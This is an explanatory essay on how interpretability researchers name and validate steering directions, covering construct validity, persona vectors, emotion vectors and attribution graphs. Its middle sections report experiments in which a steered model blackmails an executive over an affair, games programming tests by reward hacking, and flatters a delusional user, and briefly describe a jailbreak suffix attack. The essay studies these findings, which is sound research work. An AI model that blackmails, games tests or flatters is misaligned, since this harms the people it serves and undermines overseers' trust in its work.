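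The harm that can come from using the same model to write and test descriptions depends on the task. In the output test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, GPT-4o mini both wrote descriptions and judged which texts matched them. But one of the three sets of texts came from the amplified feature, so if GPT-4o mini misunderstood a word, that could not change which answer was correct. It might still have found its own descriptions easier to use than another judge would have. When a model grades replies for flattery, there is no such correct answer to check its scores against.

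### What each safeguard rules out

Held-out prompts rule out luck in the selection, provided that the researchers did not use them to choose anything, including the strength and the layer. Prompts of a different kind also show whether the effect depends on something the original prompts had in common. If the researchers found the flattery direction with requests to judge poems, they could test for luck with another 80 poems, but they would need business plans, recipes and medical questions to find out whether the direction affects anything besides the chatbot's praise of poetry.

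Random directions of the same length show how much of the effect any push of that size would produce. For example, strong steering can make the text strange, and raters may call strange text exaggerated. To account for the search as well, researchers have to pick the best random direction from the same number of candidates, using the same prompts. In the example of 1,000 useless directions, the winner's score of 0.72 is well above the average random direction's score of zero, but the best of another 1,000 random directions on the same 20 prompts would also score about 0.72.

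Networks with random weights serve a different purpose. Méloux and colleagues report that Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers that had never been trained and still found features that seemed interpretable. Texts that look as if they belong together are therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects anything the network learned. To test for this, Méloux and colleagues apply the same method to a trained network and to copies with random weights, and calculate

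p = (1 + k) / (B + 1),

where B is the number of random copies and k is how many of them score at least as well as the trained network. A small p means that random networks rarely do as well.

They tried this on BERT with classifiers trained to recognise whether film reviews were positive. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from 20 random ones at any layer. When the classifiers had to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. They also tried to predict the location of places from the activations of a small model, Pythia-160m. This time they kept the model's learned word representations and randomised only the later processing, and the last layers of the trained model still did better than the random versions.

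Random networks can do well because they still respond differently to "wonderful" and "terrible", which is enough for a classifier to learn from. The classifier still works for sorting film reviews, but its accuracy is not evidence that training gave BERT an internal state for sentiment.

With 20 random networks, p cannot be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a perfect result only just passes the usual threshold of 0.05. Passing the same threshold after correcting for tests on 12 layers would take at least 239 random networks. Méloux and colleagues themselves call passing such a test a very low bar.

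This test also suits output-defined labels poorly. A network with random weights writes nonsense, so steering it will not produce flattery, and nearly any direction in a trained chatbot would pass the test. Shuffling labels, which Méloux and colleagues also mention, works better for a contrastive direction. Researchers randomly relabel the replies "flattering" or "sober", recompute the direction and steer the trained chatbot with it. If directions computed this way increase flattery as much as the original did, the distinction between flattering and sober replies was not responsible for the effect.

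Using independent graders prevents the same mistake from affecting both the examples and the scores. The graders could be people who see only the user's work and the reply, and don't know which replies came from steering. A different language model is cheaper, but it may make the same mistake if it was trained on similar data, so it is worth checking some of its scores against people's.

Graders can also score the outputs for near misses, concepts that are easily mistaken for the one in the label. For flattery, these include politeness, enthusiasm and deserved praise. If steering raises the score for exaggerated praise by 2 points and the score for politeness by 3, "politeness direction" may be the better name. Mechanistic Validity suggests testing a "deception" feature on sarcasm, fiction and hypothetical cases, and reports that few studies do this. Such tests are a first step towards establishing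 construct validity, which means that a measurement captures the concept it is named after.

Researchers can also state in advance what result would make them give up the label. Otherwise they may choose which measure counts after seeing the data. If they test a direction that has no effect on flattery with five independent measures, the chance that at least one measure gives a significant result at the 5 per cent level is about 23 per cent. For the flattery direction, they might write, "We will drop the label if adding 4v raises the average score of independent raters by less than 0.3 on these 80 prompts."

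The condition must concern something the researchers don't already know. Mechanistic Validity points out that "the feature is not active on deceptive text" is a circular condition for a feature labelled from deceptive texts, and that asking whether steering increases deception would be better. The flattery direction got its label from steering, so a condition about its strength during unprompted flattery would be more demanding.

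Researchers may also report as a discovery something they could have worked out in advance. Rubinov (2023) estimates in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* that a problem of this kind affected more than 3,000 studies in that field over a decade. He recommends building existing knowledge into a benchmark model and testing each proposed discovery against it. For the "bridge" feature, the benchmark is the rise of 5 that researchers can calculate without running the network. If the measured rise is 5.3, researchers learn about the later layers only from the extra 0.3.

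### Circular definitions remain

These safeguards prevent circular evidence, but they don't fix a circular definition. Suppose the flattery direction passes every test. It works on new prompts of many kinds and beats the best of 1,000 random directions, and independent raters who can tell flattery from politeness agree that it produces flattery. The researchers then have good evidence that adding v makes this chatbot flatter users. But if they define "the flattery direction" as whichever direction has that effect, the claim that adding the flattery direction produces flattery is still true by definition.

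## Predictions beyond the behaviour that defines the label

If "the flattery direction" means whichever direction makes the chatbot flatter, saying that adding it produces flattery is uninformative. But the direction may also be linked to behaviour that doesn't follow from its name. It might be strong just before the chatbot gives in to a user who is wrong about a date, or adding it might make the chatbot leave bad news out of a medical summary. Psychologists argued about similar cases in the 1940s and 1950s, because they too named inner states after behaviour and had to decide when such a name meant more than the behaviour itself.

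### Intervening variables and hypothetical constructs

MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) proposed separating two kinds of concept that psychologists had been treating alike. An intervening variable only summarises relations among things people have observed. A hypothetical construct refers to a process or thing that nobody has observed, so a claim about it can be false even if all the observed relations hold. Electrical resistance is an intervening variable, because stating a wire's resistance just means stating how much current a given voltage will produce. The electron is a hypothetical construct, because physicists support claims about electrons with observations, but those claims do more than summarise the observations.

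Suppose experiments on a chatbot show that

praise = 0.5 × p × t,

where p is how proud the user sounds, from 0 to 10, and t is how many hours the user claims to have spent on the work. A researcher calls p × t the "flattery drive", D, and writes praise = 0.5 × D. If a critic asks whether the flattery drive exists, the researcher can only reply that the equation fits. A colleague could define E = 0.5 × p instead and write praise = E × t, and the two would not disagree about anything. MacCorquodale and Meehl make this point about an equation of Clark Hull's, which relates the strength of an animal's habit to four experimental variables. They could have defined 15 equivalent sets of intervening variables from it.

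Now suppose the researcher adds that D is a state of the network, that the user's pride strengthens it, and that later layers use it to choose words. MacCorquodale and Meehl, following the philosopher Reichenbach, call this addition surplus meaning. It may be wrong even if the equation fits every conversation, because the network may contain no single quantity that equals D.

Calling something a state doesn't give it surplus meaning. B. F. Skinner described emotion as a state of the organism, but MacCorquodale and Meehl count his concept as an intervening variable because he specified the state only by the stimuli that produce it and its effects on responses. The flattery role is the same kind of concept, since it is a pattern of typical causes and effects.

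A concept defined by its effects can still have factual content if researchers define it in more than one way. Physicists can measure an electric current by the silver it deposits or by how far it deflects a needle, and only experiments can establish that the two measurements agree. Similarly, if researchers define the flattery direction both by its strength on flattering text and by the effect of adding it, finding one vector that meets both conditions is a discovery.

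MacCorquodale and Meehl worried most about words that are introduced as summaries and later used as causes. A psychoanalyst might introduce "libido" as a general term for sexual needs, then explain a symptom by saying that the libido was dammed up and flowed back into an earlier channel. The original definition contained nothing about flowing, and no known nervous tissue behaves like that. The meaning of "the flattery direction" can change in the same way. The term first summarises what happens when researchers add v, but someone might later write that flattery built up over a long conversation until it spilled out. This implies that the strength of v grows from one turn to the next, which nobody has measured.

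Psychologists have long disagreed about whether to treat inner causes as real or as "useful fictions". *Deconstructing, reconstructing, preserving Paul E Meehl's legacy of construct validity* traces this debate from Jeremy Bentham onwards. Interpretability researchers can avoid part of it because they can read every activation in a chatbot. The strength of v is therefore an observed number, and any surplus meaning comes from the word "flattery".

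### Construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, asked how anyone could show that a test measures something like anxiety without a perfect measure of anxiety to compare it with. For example, suppose scores on test X have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but anyone who says that X measures proneness to anxiety has to address other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition.

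The two explanations predict different results. If X measures ambition, it should correlate with students' career aims, and it may not predict sweating when the threat is to their money. If X measures anxiety, it should correlate with how tense their friends think they are. In the example, X correlates at 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and hardly at all with career aims, which is evidence for anxiety and against ambition.

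Cronbach and Meehl define a construct's nomological network as the system of laws that connects it with observations and other constructs. In their view, people learn more about a construct such as anxiety by adding laws to its network or making existing ones more precise, and a claim to measure anxiety is untenable if its predictions repeatedly fail.

Cronbach and Meehl's best example is the Pd scale, part of the MMPI personality questionnaire. Psychologists developed it using hospital patients with a diagnosis of psychopathic personality. Later studies found high scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, pupils whose classmates thought them irresponsible, and professional actors. Cronbach and Meehl challenge the reader to write a short description of behaviour that fits both the hunters and the actors. They say that any clinician familiar with the questionnaire would have predicted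 the actors' scores, so clinicians' idea of the trait must have included more than the original diagnosis. These successes would be more convincing if listed alongside failed predictions, because a vague enough idea of a trait can fit almost any group.

The original criterion can even become unimportant. People first recognised temperature by touch, and valued thermometers partly because the readings agreed with what they felt. But thermometer readings were more consistent with one another, and with facts such as melting points, than judgements by touch were, so people now believe the thermometer when the two disagree. Raters' judgements of flattery are the equivalent of touch, and people do not yet have reason to trust any direction in a chatbot over those judgements.

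### "He hit him because he is aggressive"

Critics of personality psychology have long complained that traits explain nothing, because the explanations are circular. For example, we might say that a man hit someone because he is aggressive, when our only evidence that he is aggressive is that he hit someone.

The usual reply is that traits predict behaviour in new situations. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 men in a town hit someone last year. Over the next month, 40 of those 100 shout at a football referee, compared with 90 of the other 900. If we learn that a man hit someone last year, the chance that he will shout at a referee rises from 13 to 40 per cent, which nobody could have deduced from the meaning of "hit".

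The reply does not justify every use of the word. If the blow is the only evidence that the man is aggressive, then explaining the blow by his aggressiveness is a guess that he has a lasting tendency. The guess could be false, because an insult that would have provoked anyone may have caused the blow. To support the guess, people would have to know how he behaved on other occasions.

Successful prediction does not require an inner mechanism either. Cronbach and Meehl allow for constructs that are only inductive summaries, which group some kinds of behaviour and predict that similar kinds will belong to the group. "Aggressive" could be such a summary even if hitting people and shouting at referees have different causes in the brain.

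People also have to agree on what the trait includes. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another also includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it measures something else. Researchers who build a "sycophancy vector" should therefore say whether sycophancy includes giving in to a user's false claim, praising bad work, or both.

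Language models' answers to personality questionnaires show why one kind of evidence is not enough. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that models trained to follow instructions gave steadier answers on five of six traits than models without that training, and that their traits were related to one another much as they are in people. But it also reports a dissociation between the models' self-descriptions and their behaviour.

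### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to monitor and control character traits in language models. A persona vector is a contrastive direction for a trait, and building one is mostly automatic. In *PERSONA* (2026), a language model takes a description of the trait and writes system prompts (standing instructions) that encourage or suppress the trait, questions that could elicit it, and a guide for scoring the answers.

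*Persona Matters* (2026), which follows Chen and colleagues, uses 20 questions and five versions of the instructions for each of seven traits. The model answers each question under instructions that encourage the trait and under instructions that suppress it. GPT-4.1-mini scores the answers for following the instructions and for coherence, and the researchers keep only those that reach 50 out of 100 on both. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations over the two sets of remaining answers.

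The procedure guarantees two results. The scoring ensures that the instructions changed the behaviour, and the subtraction ensures that the vector is stronger, on average, over the encouraged answers than over the suppressed ones. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied the procedure to 240 traits and dropped any for which too few pairs of instructions produced answers at least 50 points apart, so it is not a discovery that models can display the remaining traits when told to.

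The instructions, questions and scoring guide all come from one description, so a misunderstanding of the trait can affect all three. *PERSONA* normally uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write the instructions, but found that its vectors still performed well on a personality benchmark when small open models wrote the instructions. The vectors therefore don't depend on one model's habits, although several language models could share the same misunderstanding.

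To use a persona vector as a warning, researchers have to measure its strength before the model answers. The vector is computed from activations over finished answers, so its construction doesn't guarantee that its strength at the end of a prompt will predict anything. *Neural Transparency* (2025) ran a related test. Claude Haiku, a small model, wrote five system prompts for each of five levels of a trait, and the researchers compared these levels with scores calculated from the trait's persona vector. The scores generally rose linearly with the level, but the relationship was notably weak for hallucination (making up facts), which suggests that the test could have failed.

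However, this compares the vector with the instructions, which the model may not follow. A better test would correlate the strength of the vector before the answer with independent ratings of the answer. It would also use prompts that look alike, because if they range from "never flatter anyone" to "flatter everyone", people can predict the answers by reading the prompts, and the vector doesn't improve the prediction.

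Persona vectors also suggest a prediction about fine-tuning, the further training that developers give a finished model. If training makes a model ruder, its activations should shift along the impoliteness vector. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) calculates a shift by subtracting a trait vector's average strength over the original model's answers from its average over the fine-tuned model's answers, and dividing by the standard deviation over the original answers. For example, if the averages are 2 and 5.6 and the standard deviation is 1.5, the shift is

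(5.6 − 2) / 1.5 = 2.4.

One fine-tuned version shifted by this much on impoliteness, and by 2.1 on apathy, 1.6 on humour and 1.5 on evil. Reference-guided training and online reinforcement learning shifted each of the seven traits by at most about 0.3.

The calculation passes both sets of answers through the original model, so the shift in the first version's impoliteness vector measures the new model's text, not its internal state. Like a rater's score, the shift is evidence that the answers are ruder, but it can't explain why the first version became rude, because it was calculated from those answers. The study describes its named directions as "operational readouts" rather than independent psychological assessments.

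To test the prediction, researchers would have to fine-tune many models, measure each model's own activations before it answers, and correlate the shifts in activations with independent ratings of the answers. They would need a separate correlation for each trait, since a combined figure could hide one bad vector among six good ones. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* likewise warns that its pooled associations do not validate the interpretation of every trait.

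There is stronger evidence that a persona vector can work outside the model it came from. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors from one model at different points in its training and added them to another model, Apertus-8B. A sycophancy vector extracted after 12.6 billion training tokens, about 0.2 per cent of the first model's eventual total, raised Apertus-8B's sycophancy score by 4.7 points. One extracted after 21 billion tokens raised it by 6.4. The transfer could easily have failed, because two models may use different directions for the same behaviour, as models A and B did for flattery.

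*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies persona vectors to 53 traits. It adds each vector at five strengths and classifies the trait by how the behaviour changes as the strength rises. It also adds the vectors for two traits at once. Even if each vector works alone, we cannot infer from how the vectors were constructed whether a model steered towards both humour and apathy will show both, one or neither.

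### Emotion vectors derived from stories

The 171 emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic derived from Claude Sonnet 4.5's stories are a better test, because the researchers then examined behaviour very different from those stories. The instructions for the stories banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so Claude had to convey desperation, for example, through what a character did, said, thought and physically felt. The researchers left out the first 49 tokens of each story, where the emotion might not yet be clear. They also removed from the vectors the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral dialogues, in case these were unrelated to emotion.

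They then looked for the vectors in other contexts. In a large collection of documents, each vector was strongest in passages that illustrated its emotion. The vectors also responded to emotions that users' messages implied but did not name. For example, the "desperate" vector was active when a user had been out of work for 18 months, had no savings left and had just received an eviction notice.

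In another test, a user reported taking Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous in large doses. As the reported dose rose, the "afraid" vector became stronger and the "calm" vector weaker, although the rest of the message stayed almost the same. The "afraid" vector therefore couldn't have been responding only to frightening words.

The researchers also compared activations at the end of the user's message with those at the last token before the reply. They used eight messages in which the user's mood differed from the mood a good reply would have, such as one from a user cheerfully ignoring chest pains. The strengths of the emotion vectors just before the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with their average strengths over the first 20 tokens of the reply, compared with 0.59 for their strengths at the end of the user's message. Some information about the tone of the reply is therefore present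 before the reply begins. But the study used the same vectors to measure the reply itself, so the correlation does not show how well the vectors would predict an independent reader's judgement of its tone.

### Preferences, cheating and blackmail

Anthropic next asked whether the vectors were related to the model's stated preferences. The researchers wrote 64 activities and had the model choose one from each pair, in both orders, which made 4,032 choices. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

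The strength of the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity correlated with that activity's score at 0.71. For "hostile", the correlation was −0.74. Luck is not a plausible explanation, even though these are among the more extreme of 171 correlations. With 64 activities, the correlations of unrelated vectors would have a standard deviation of about 0.126, and the highest of 171 would typically be around 0.34. A less favourable explanation is that the activities include fraud and other obvious wrongs, so any direction that separates pleasant from unpleasant text would predict the scores well.

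The researchers then added a vector while the model read half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a model that had been choosing an activity half the time would choose it about 77 per cent of the time after the first change and 15 per cent after the second. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering with a vector correlated at 0.85 with that vector's original correlation with preference.

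The stories do not guarantee that figure. But many of the vectors differ mainly in how pleasant the emotion is, so the figure does not amount to 35 separate confirmations. The experiment also concerns stated preferences, and *The Personality Illusion* gives a reason not to assume that these match behaviour.

The experiments on misbehaviour avoid that problem. One was the blackmail test involving an executive's affair, and another used programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. In one task, the model had to add up a list of numbers faster than the programming language allowed. All the test lists rose in equal steps, so the model could pass by using a formula that gives wrong answers for most other lists. Passing a test without doing the task is called reward hacking.

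The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model misbehaved in one version of the blackmail test and in the list task. The added or subtracted vector was a twentieth as long as the layer's typical activations.

| Vector | Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desperate | Blackmail | 0 | 22 | 72 |
| Calm | Blackmail | 66 | 22 | 0 |
| Desperate | Reward hacking | 0 | 30 | 100 |
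| Calm | Reward hacking | 100 | 30 | 0 |

Across seven programming tasks, subtracting the "desperate" vector at twice this strength gave a reward hacking rate of about 5 per cent, and adding it gave about 70 per cent. Subtracting the "calm" vector at the same strength gave about 65 per cent, and adding it gave about 10 per cent.

Other vectors had less predictable effects. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so unpleasantness alone does not explain the effect of "desperate". A little of the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but a lot of it reduced blackmail because the model exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. Adding "calm", "happy" or "loving" made the model more sycophantic. With "loving" added, for example, the model told a user who believed that his paintings predicted disasters to stop fearing his gift. Since "calm" also reduced cheating, a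 developer who added it to make the model safer would make it more sycophantic as well.

The researchers constructed the "desperate" vector to be stronger in stories about desperation than in the average story. Its effects on blackmail and reward hacking are real findings because the construction did not guarantee them. If the researchers had instead chosen the vector because it increased blackmail and then called it "desperate", the increase in blackmail would have been part of the label's definition.

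The stories may still have made these findings more likely. Claude had to show each emotion partly through characters' actions, and desperate characters often do drastic things. The vector may therefore partly represent drastic action, which would help explain the blackmail. It is harder to see how stories about topics such as evictions and rejected manuscripts could determine what the model does when a software test fails.

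Some evidence also suggests that the vector matters at its ordinary strength. In six versions of the blackmail test, each run 50 times, the "desperate" vector tended to be stronger before the reply in versions that produced more blackmail. Six versions are very few, though, and a more threatening email could strengthen the vector and increase blackmail without one causing the other. Subtracting the vector reduced blackmail from 22 per cent to zero, which is better evidence, provided that the subtraction left the activations within their normal range.

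### What counts as a functional emotion

Anthropic says Claude has functional emotions. It defines these as patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on people under the influence of an emotion and depend on internal representations of emotion concepts. The definition does not require Claude to feel anything.

If functional desperation means a pattern of desperate behaviour with a certain internal cause, then saying it caused the cheating is partly circular, because the cheating is part of that pattern. It is better to cite the strength of the "desperate" vector, which researchers can measure before the model cheats and change without referring to cheating.

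The definition is also weaker than a functionalist's, which would cover the emotion's whole functional role. A model could meet Anthropic's definition if a representation of desperation led it to behave as desperate people do, even if that representation had none of desperation's other usual effects.

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, makes a similar criticism. She starts from four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for saying that a language model has a representation such as a belief:

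- Accuracy means that the representation is reliably correct where the model ought to be right.
- Coherence means that it obeys consistency conditions, for example by staying the same when a sentence is reworded.
- Uniformity means that the same way of reading it works across different subjects.
- Use means that it plays its characteristic part in producing the model's output.

Zare thinks the steering results support use only in a weak sense. They show that the vectors affect behaviour, but not that they affect appraisal, attention, memory and readiness to act all at once, as an emotion does. Coherence has partial support, because similar emotions have similar vectors, but nobody has systematically tested whether the vectors stay the same when the wording changes. Uniformity is not yet established. Accuracy does not apply, since an emotion cannot be true or false. The nearest equivalent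 is whether the emotion suits the situation, which an experiment on blackmail rates does not measure.

### The concept of desperation and the state

A representation of the concept of desperation need not be a state of desperation. A novelist needs the concept to write about a desperate character, but can be cheerful while doing so. Since the vectors come from stories about characters, the natural interpretation is that they represent concepts.

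Much of the evidence supports this. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector rose sharply while the model was reading about the executive's desperation, in an email where he begged a colleague to keep his secret. Anthropic also found that the vectors for the current speaker's emotions were much the same whether the speaker was the user, the Assistant or an invented person, and found no separate set for the Assistant.

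The vectors mainly tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The researchers looked for a more lasting state by training a classifier on conversations in which characters hid their emotions or talked about other things. It picked the right emotion from 15 options in 39 to 83 per cent of test cases, depending on the kind of conversation, compared with about 7 per cent by guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little to do with emotion. They suspect it learned peculiarities of the training conversations. A lasting state may still exist in a form they did not look for, or the model may retrieve the emotion from earlier text whenever it needs it.

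The "desperate" vector became stronger as the model failed one test after another, but each failure also gave the model more text about failing. It would therefore be wrong to say that desperation accumulates in the model until it cheats. The vector's definition does not include a store that fills up, and the measurements do not support one. MacCorquodale and Meehl found the same mistake in talk of libido.

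Steering cannot show whether the model is in a state of desperation that makes it cheat or uses a concept of desperation to determine what the Assistant does next, because strengthening either one will produce more cheating. Researchers therefore need predictions on which the two accounts differ. For example, a desperate person often overlooks a harmless way out. Researchers could mention such a way out early in the conversation and test whether strengthening the vector makes the model less able to recall it, even when someone asks about it directly.

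We can explain the cheating without settling this question. The claim that the model cheated more often because the "desperate" vector was stronger could be true on either account. A claim that the model suffered would need much more support, and Anthropic says its results are not evidence of subjective experience.

### Whether steering changes the character

The added vector may instead make the model continue the conversation as a story about somebody desperate. The vectors come from fiction, and the blackmail test reads like a thriller, with an affair and only minutes left before the deadline. When the researchers subtracted the "calm" vector, the model wrote in capital letters that it had to choose between blackmail and death. They used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final one was too likely to recognise the situation as a test. If the steered model is writing a thriller,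 the experiment may reveal little about how the Assistant normally behaves.

Anthropic replies that the Assistant is a character the model has been trained to play, so whatever shapes the model's characters also shapes its behaviour. Anthropic's summary of the study compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. The reply is convincing if steering makes the usual Assistant more desperate, but less so if steering replaces the Assistant with a different character, which users would not normally meet.

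The programming results favour the first possibility. With the "desperate" vector added, the model sometimes cheated while writing calm, methodical prose, whereas a story about a desperate programmer would probably show the desperation. Subtracting the vector reduced cheating on the list task from 30 per cent to zero, which is even harder to explain as the result of prompting the model to write such a story. The researchers also obtained similar vectors from dialogues instead of third-person stories, although those dialogues were fictional too.

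Researchers could test the two possibilities more directly by measuring behaviour that has nothing to do with desperation. If steering replaces the Assistant, the model may call itself by a different name, change its style in unrelated answers or ignore instructions about formatting. If steering only makes the Assistant more desperate, most of this behaviour should stay the same.

### From 171 vectors to 1,036

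*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, October 2026) extended the story method to 1,036 concepts relevant to AI safety. The researchers gave each concept an opposite, because the same word can suggest different directions depending on the contrast. For example, they paired reward hacking with genuinely pursuing a goal. For each pair, humans wrote only a description of one or two sentences. Two language models then wrote 1,000 stories for each side, in five languages and ten genres. The full set of about two million stories cost roughly $500.

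A vector can separate new stories well even when it takes more stories to get a stable direction. Vectors built from eight stories on each side scored between 0.81 and 0.93 at separating new stories, where guessing gives 0.5. But two vectors for the same concept, each built from a different eight stories, had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories the similarity was above 0.9, and vectors built from two halves of the full set pointed in almost the same direction.

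To check the vectors on real text, Scherbakov and colleagues used 128,000 chatbot conversations and 128,000 web texts. For each side of each pair, they selected the 128 texts in which the vector pointed most strongly toward that side. A language model then judged whether the marked words clearly expressed the concept. Every pair had at least one confirmed example in each of three model families, and around nine in ten pairs had at least 64.

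Requiring only one success is a low standard when the judge sees so many candidates. Common contrasts, such as formal and casual language, produced the most examples and would probably also appear often in randomly chosen texts. Looking only at a feature's strongest activations can also miss a second meaning that appears at weaker activations, as it did for the feature that was active on both coffee and coffins.

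For the steering check, the researchers wrote neutral prompts on the theme of each pair and steered the model towards each side in turn. As in AxBench, a language model rated each answer out of 2 for concept, relevance and fluency, and the score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. At the best layer and steering strength, the average score was between 1.18 and 1.27. These scores are much higher than those in AxBench, but the tests are not comparable because these prompts were already about the concept's theme.

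It is also hard to interpret such a score without the score for unsteered answers. An unsteered answer with a rating of 1 for the concept and 2 for the other qualities would already score

3 / (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5.

In one published example, without steering, Llama wrote that hard work can change people's circumstances. Steering it towards "hardiness" produced nearly the same answer. Steering it towards "helplessness" made it write that people born into poverty rarely escape, and this change is much better evidence that the vector had an effect than the "hardiness" result.

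The vectors also helped against a kind of attack that the stories did not cover, in which an attacker adds a string of apparently meaningless characters to a harmful request to make a model comply. Scherbakov and colleagues found the safety-related vectors along which such a string changed the activations most, and steered the activations the opposite way. The average harmfulness score of the replies fell from 0.527 to 0.079 in Qwen and from 0.340 to 0.201 in Llama. Steering along random directions instead gave scores of 0.377 and 0.332. Steering with the chosen vectors led to almost no refusals of harmless requests. The researchers had chosen them by how the attack changed the activations, not by how well they blocked the attack, so the selection did not guarantee this success.

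In another test, they measured all the vectors while models tried to complete impossible programming tasks like Anthropic's. The side of a vector labelled "fear" became stronger during the task in all three models, which fits the earlier results for "desperate". But in Qwen, the "sycophancy" vector rose whenever the model ran the tests and fell when it went back to writing code, although there was nobody to flatter in either case. Perhaps the vector partly represents hoping for approval, or waiting for a verdict. Scherbakov and colleagues say that a strong reading may come from a nearby or related direction, so we can't tell what the vector represents from the reading alone.

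## From a label to the mechanism behind it

Qwen's "sycophancy" vector rose during software tests, but researchers could not tell from its name what it represented. To find out, they would have to trace what strengthens the vector and what later layers do with it. Labels defined by effects also require this tracing, but they show researchers which part to examine first.

Research on opium followed this course. In the early 1800s, the pharmacist Friedrich Sertürner separated opium into its ingredients and tested them on animals to find the one that caused sleep. He named it after Morpheus, the Greek god of dreams, so "morphine" began as a label defined by an effect. Biologists later found that morphine attaches to receptors on nerve cells, which then fire less and release less of the chemicals that affect other cells. Unlike "dormitive virtue", this mechanism explains why naloxone, a drug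 that occupies the same receptors without activating them, can wake someone who has taken too much morphine.

### Functional analysis

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, describes how to explain something a system can do by breaking that ability into simpler ones. For example, a factory can make a product that no single station on its assembly line can make, because each station performs one small task and the stations work in a certain order.

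According to Cummins, an analysis of a system's ability explains more if the parts' abilities are much simpler than the whole system's, if they are of a different kind, and if the way the parts are organised accounts for much of the system's ability. "The chatbot flatters because it has a flattery direction" explains little by any of these criteria, because it cites one part with the same ability as the whole. It would be better to cite one component that detects that the user wrote the text and another that raises the scores of words of praise, and to explain how the first affects the second.

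A functional analysis can predict what a system does and still be wrong about how the system does it. A calculator could multiply by repeated addition or by looking up answers in a table, and an analysis describing either method would predict the correct product. Mechanist philosophers therefore also require that the parts named in the analysis exist in the system. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a final one. Piccinini and Craver (2011) argue that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism, which researchers complete by finding the parts that do each job.

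### Why Claude answered "Austin"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues looked for such parts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. In one example, they gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

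The researchers used an attribution graph, a diagram of how features affect one another and the output on a single prompt. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, which had 30 million of them. A transcoder learns to reproduce the output of a layer's neurons from their input, whereas an SAE learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from those same activations. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the activations at one layer and can help reproduce the neurons' output at that layer and all later ones.

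The value of each arrow in the graph is the activation of the feature it starts from multiplied by the strength of the connection. For example, if a Texas feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to another feature has a strength of 0.5, it contributes 2 to that feature's input. The values of all the arrows into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature is active if that total exceeds a threshold.

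*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers labelled features, mostly by hand. Many features in early layers respond to particular words, and the researchers named them after those words. Many in late layers directly promote a particular token, and the researchers gave these names such as "say Austin". To label the more abstract features in between, they looked at the texts that activated each feature, the tokens it promoted and the features it connected to. They then grouped features that played a similar role on the prompt, such as several that respond to Texas.

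"Say Austin" is therefore an output-defined label. Saying that the "say Austin" features were active rules out the possibility that the answer came entirely by another route, but it doesn't explain why those features were active or what Claude would have answered for another city.

The rest of the graph helps with both. The "Dallas" features strengthen the "Texas" features, and the "capital" features strengthen a group called "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then both strengthen "say Austin". In a simplified version with invented numbers, suppose that "Texas" adds 2 to the score of every large Texan city, and "say a capital" adds 2 to every state capital:

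- Austin: 2 + 2 = 4
- Houston: 2 + 0 = 2
- Sacramento: 0 + 2 = 2

Austin scores highest because it is the only city that both groups promote. If "California" replaced "Texas", Sacramento would score 4 and Austin 2. With neither state active, the state capitals would tie at 2. With "Texas" active but not "say a capital", Houston would score the same as Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues tested these predictions on Claude itself. When they inhibited the "Dallas" features, "Texas" and "say Austin" became weaker, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model no longer answered with capitals. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of "California" features. When they suppressed "Texas" in the original prompt and activated "California", the model answered "Sacramento".

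This last test is similar to an interchange intervention and is the best evidence for the two-step explanation. If the "Texas" features merely promoted the word "Austin", suppressing them could still make "Austin" less likely, but replacing them with "California" features would not be expected to produce California's capital. Replacing them with features for places that are not US states sometimes took a stronger intervention, so the second step may work best for states.

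The graph also has direct arrows from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Claude apparently used a memorised association in addition to the two steps through Texas.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) looked for the same kind of intermediate step by automatically labelling the graphs for 100 questions about capitals, half involving a US state and half a country. The automated procedure found a group of features for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them, and a person found such a feature in two of the other three. The intermediate concept is therefore usually present, but researchers would have to change it in each case to show that the answers depended on it.

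### Checking a "say X" label

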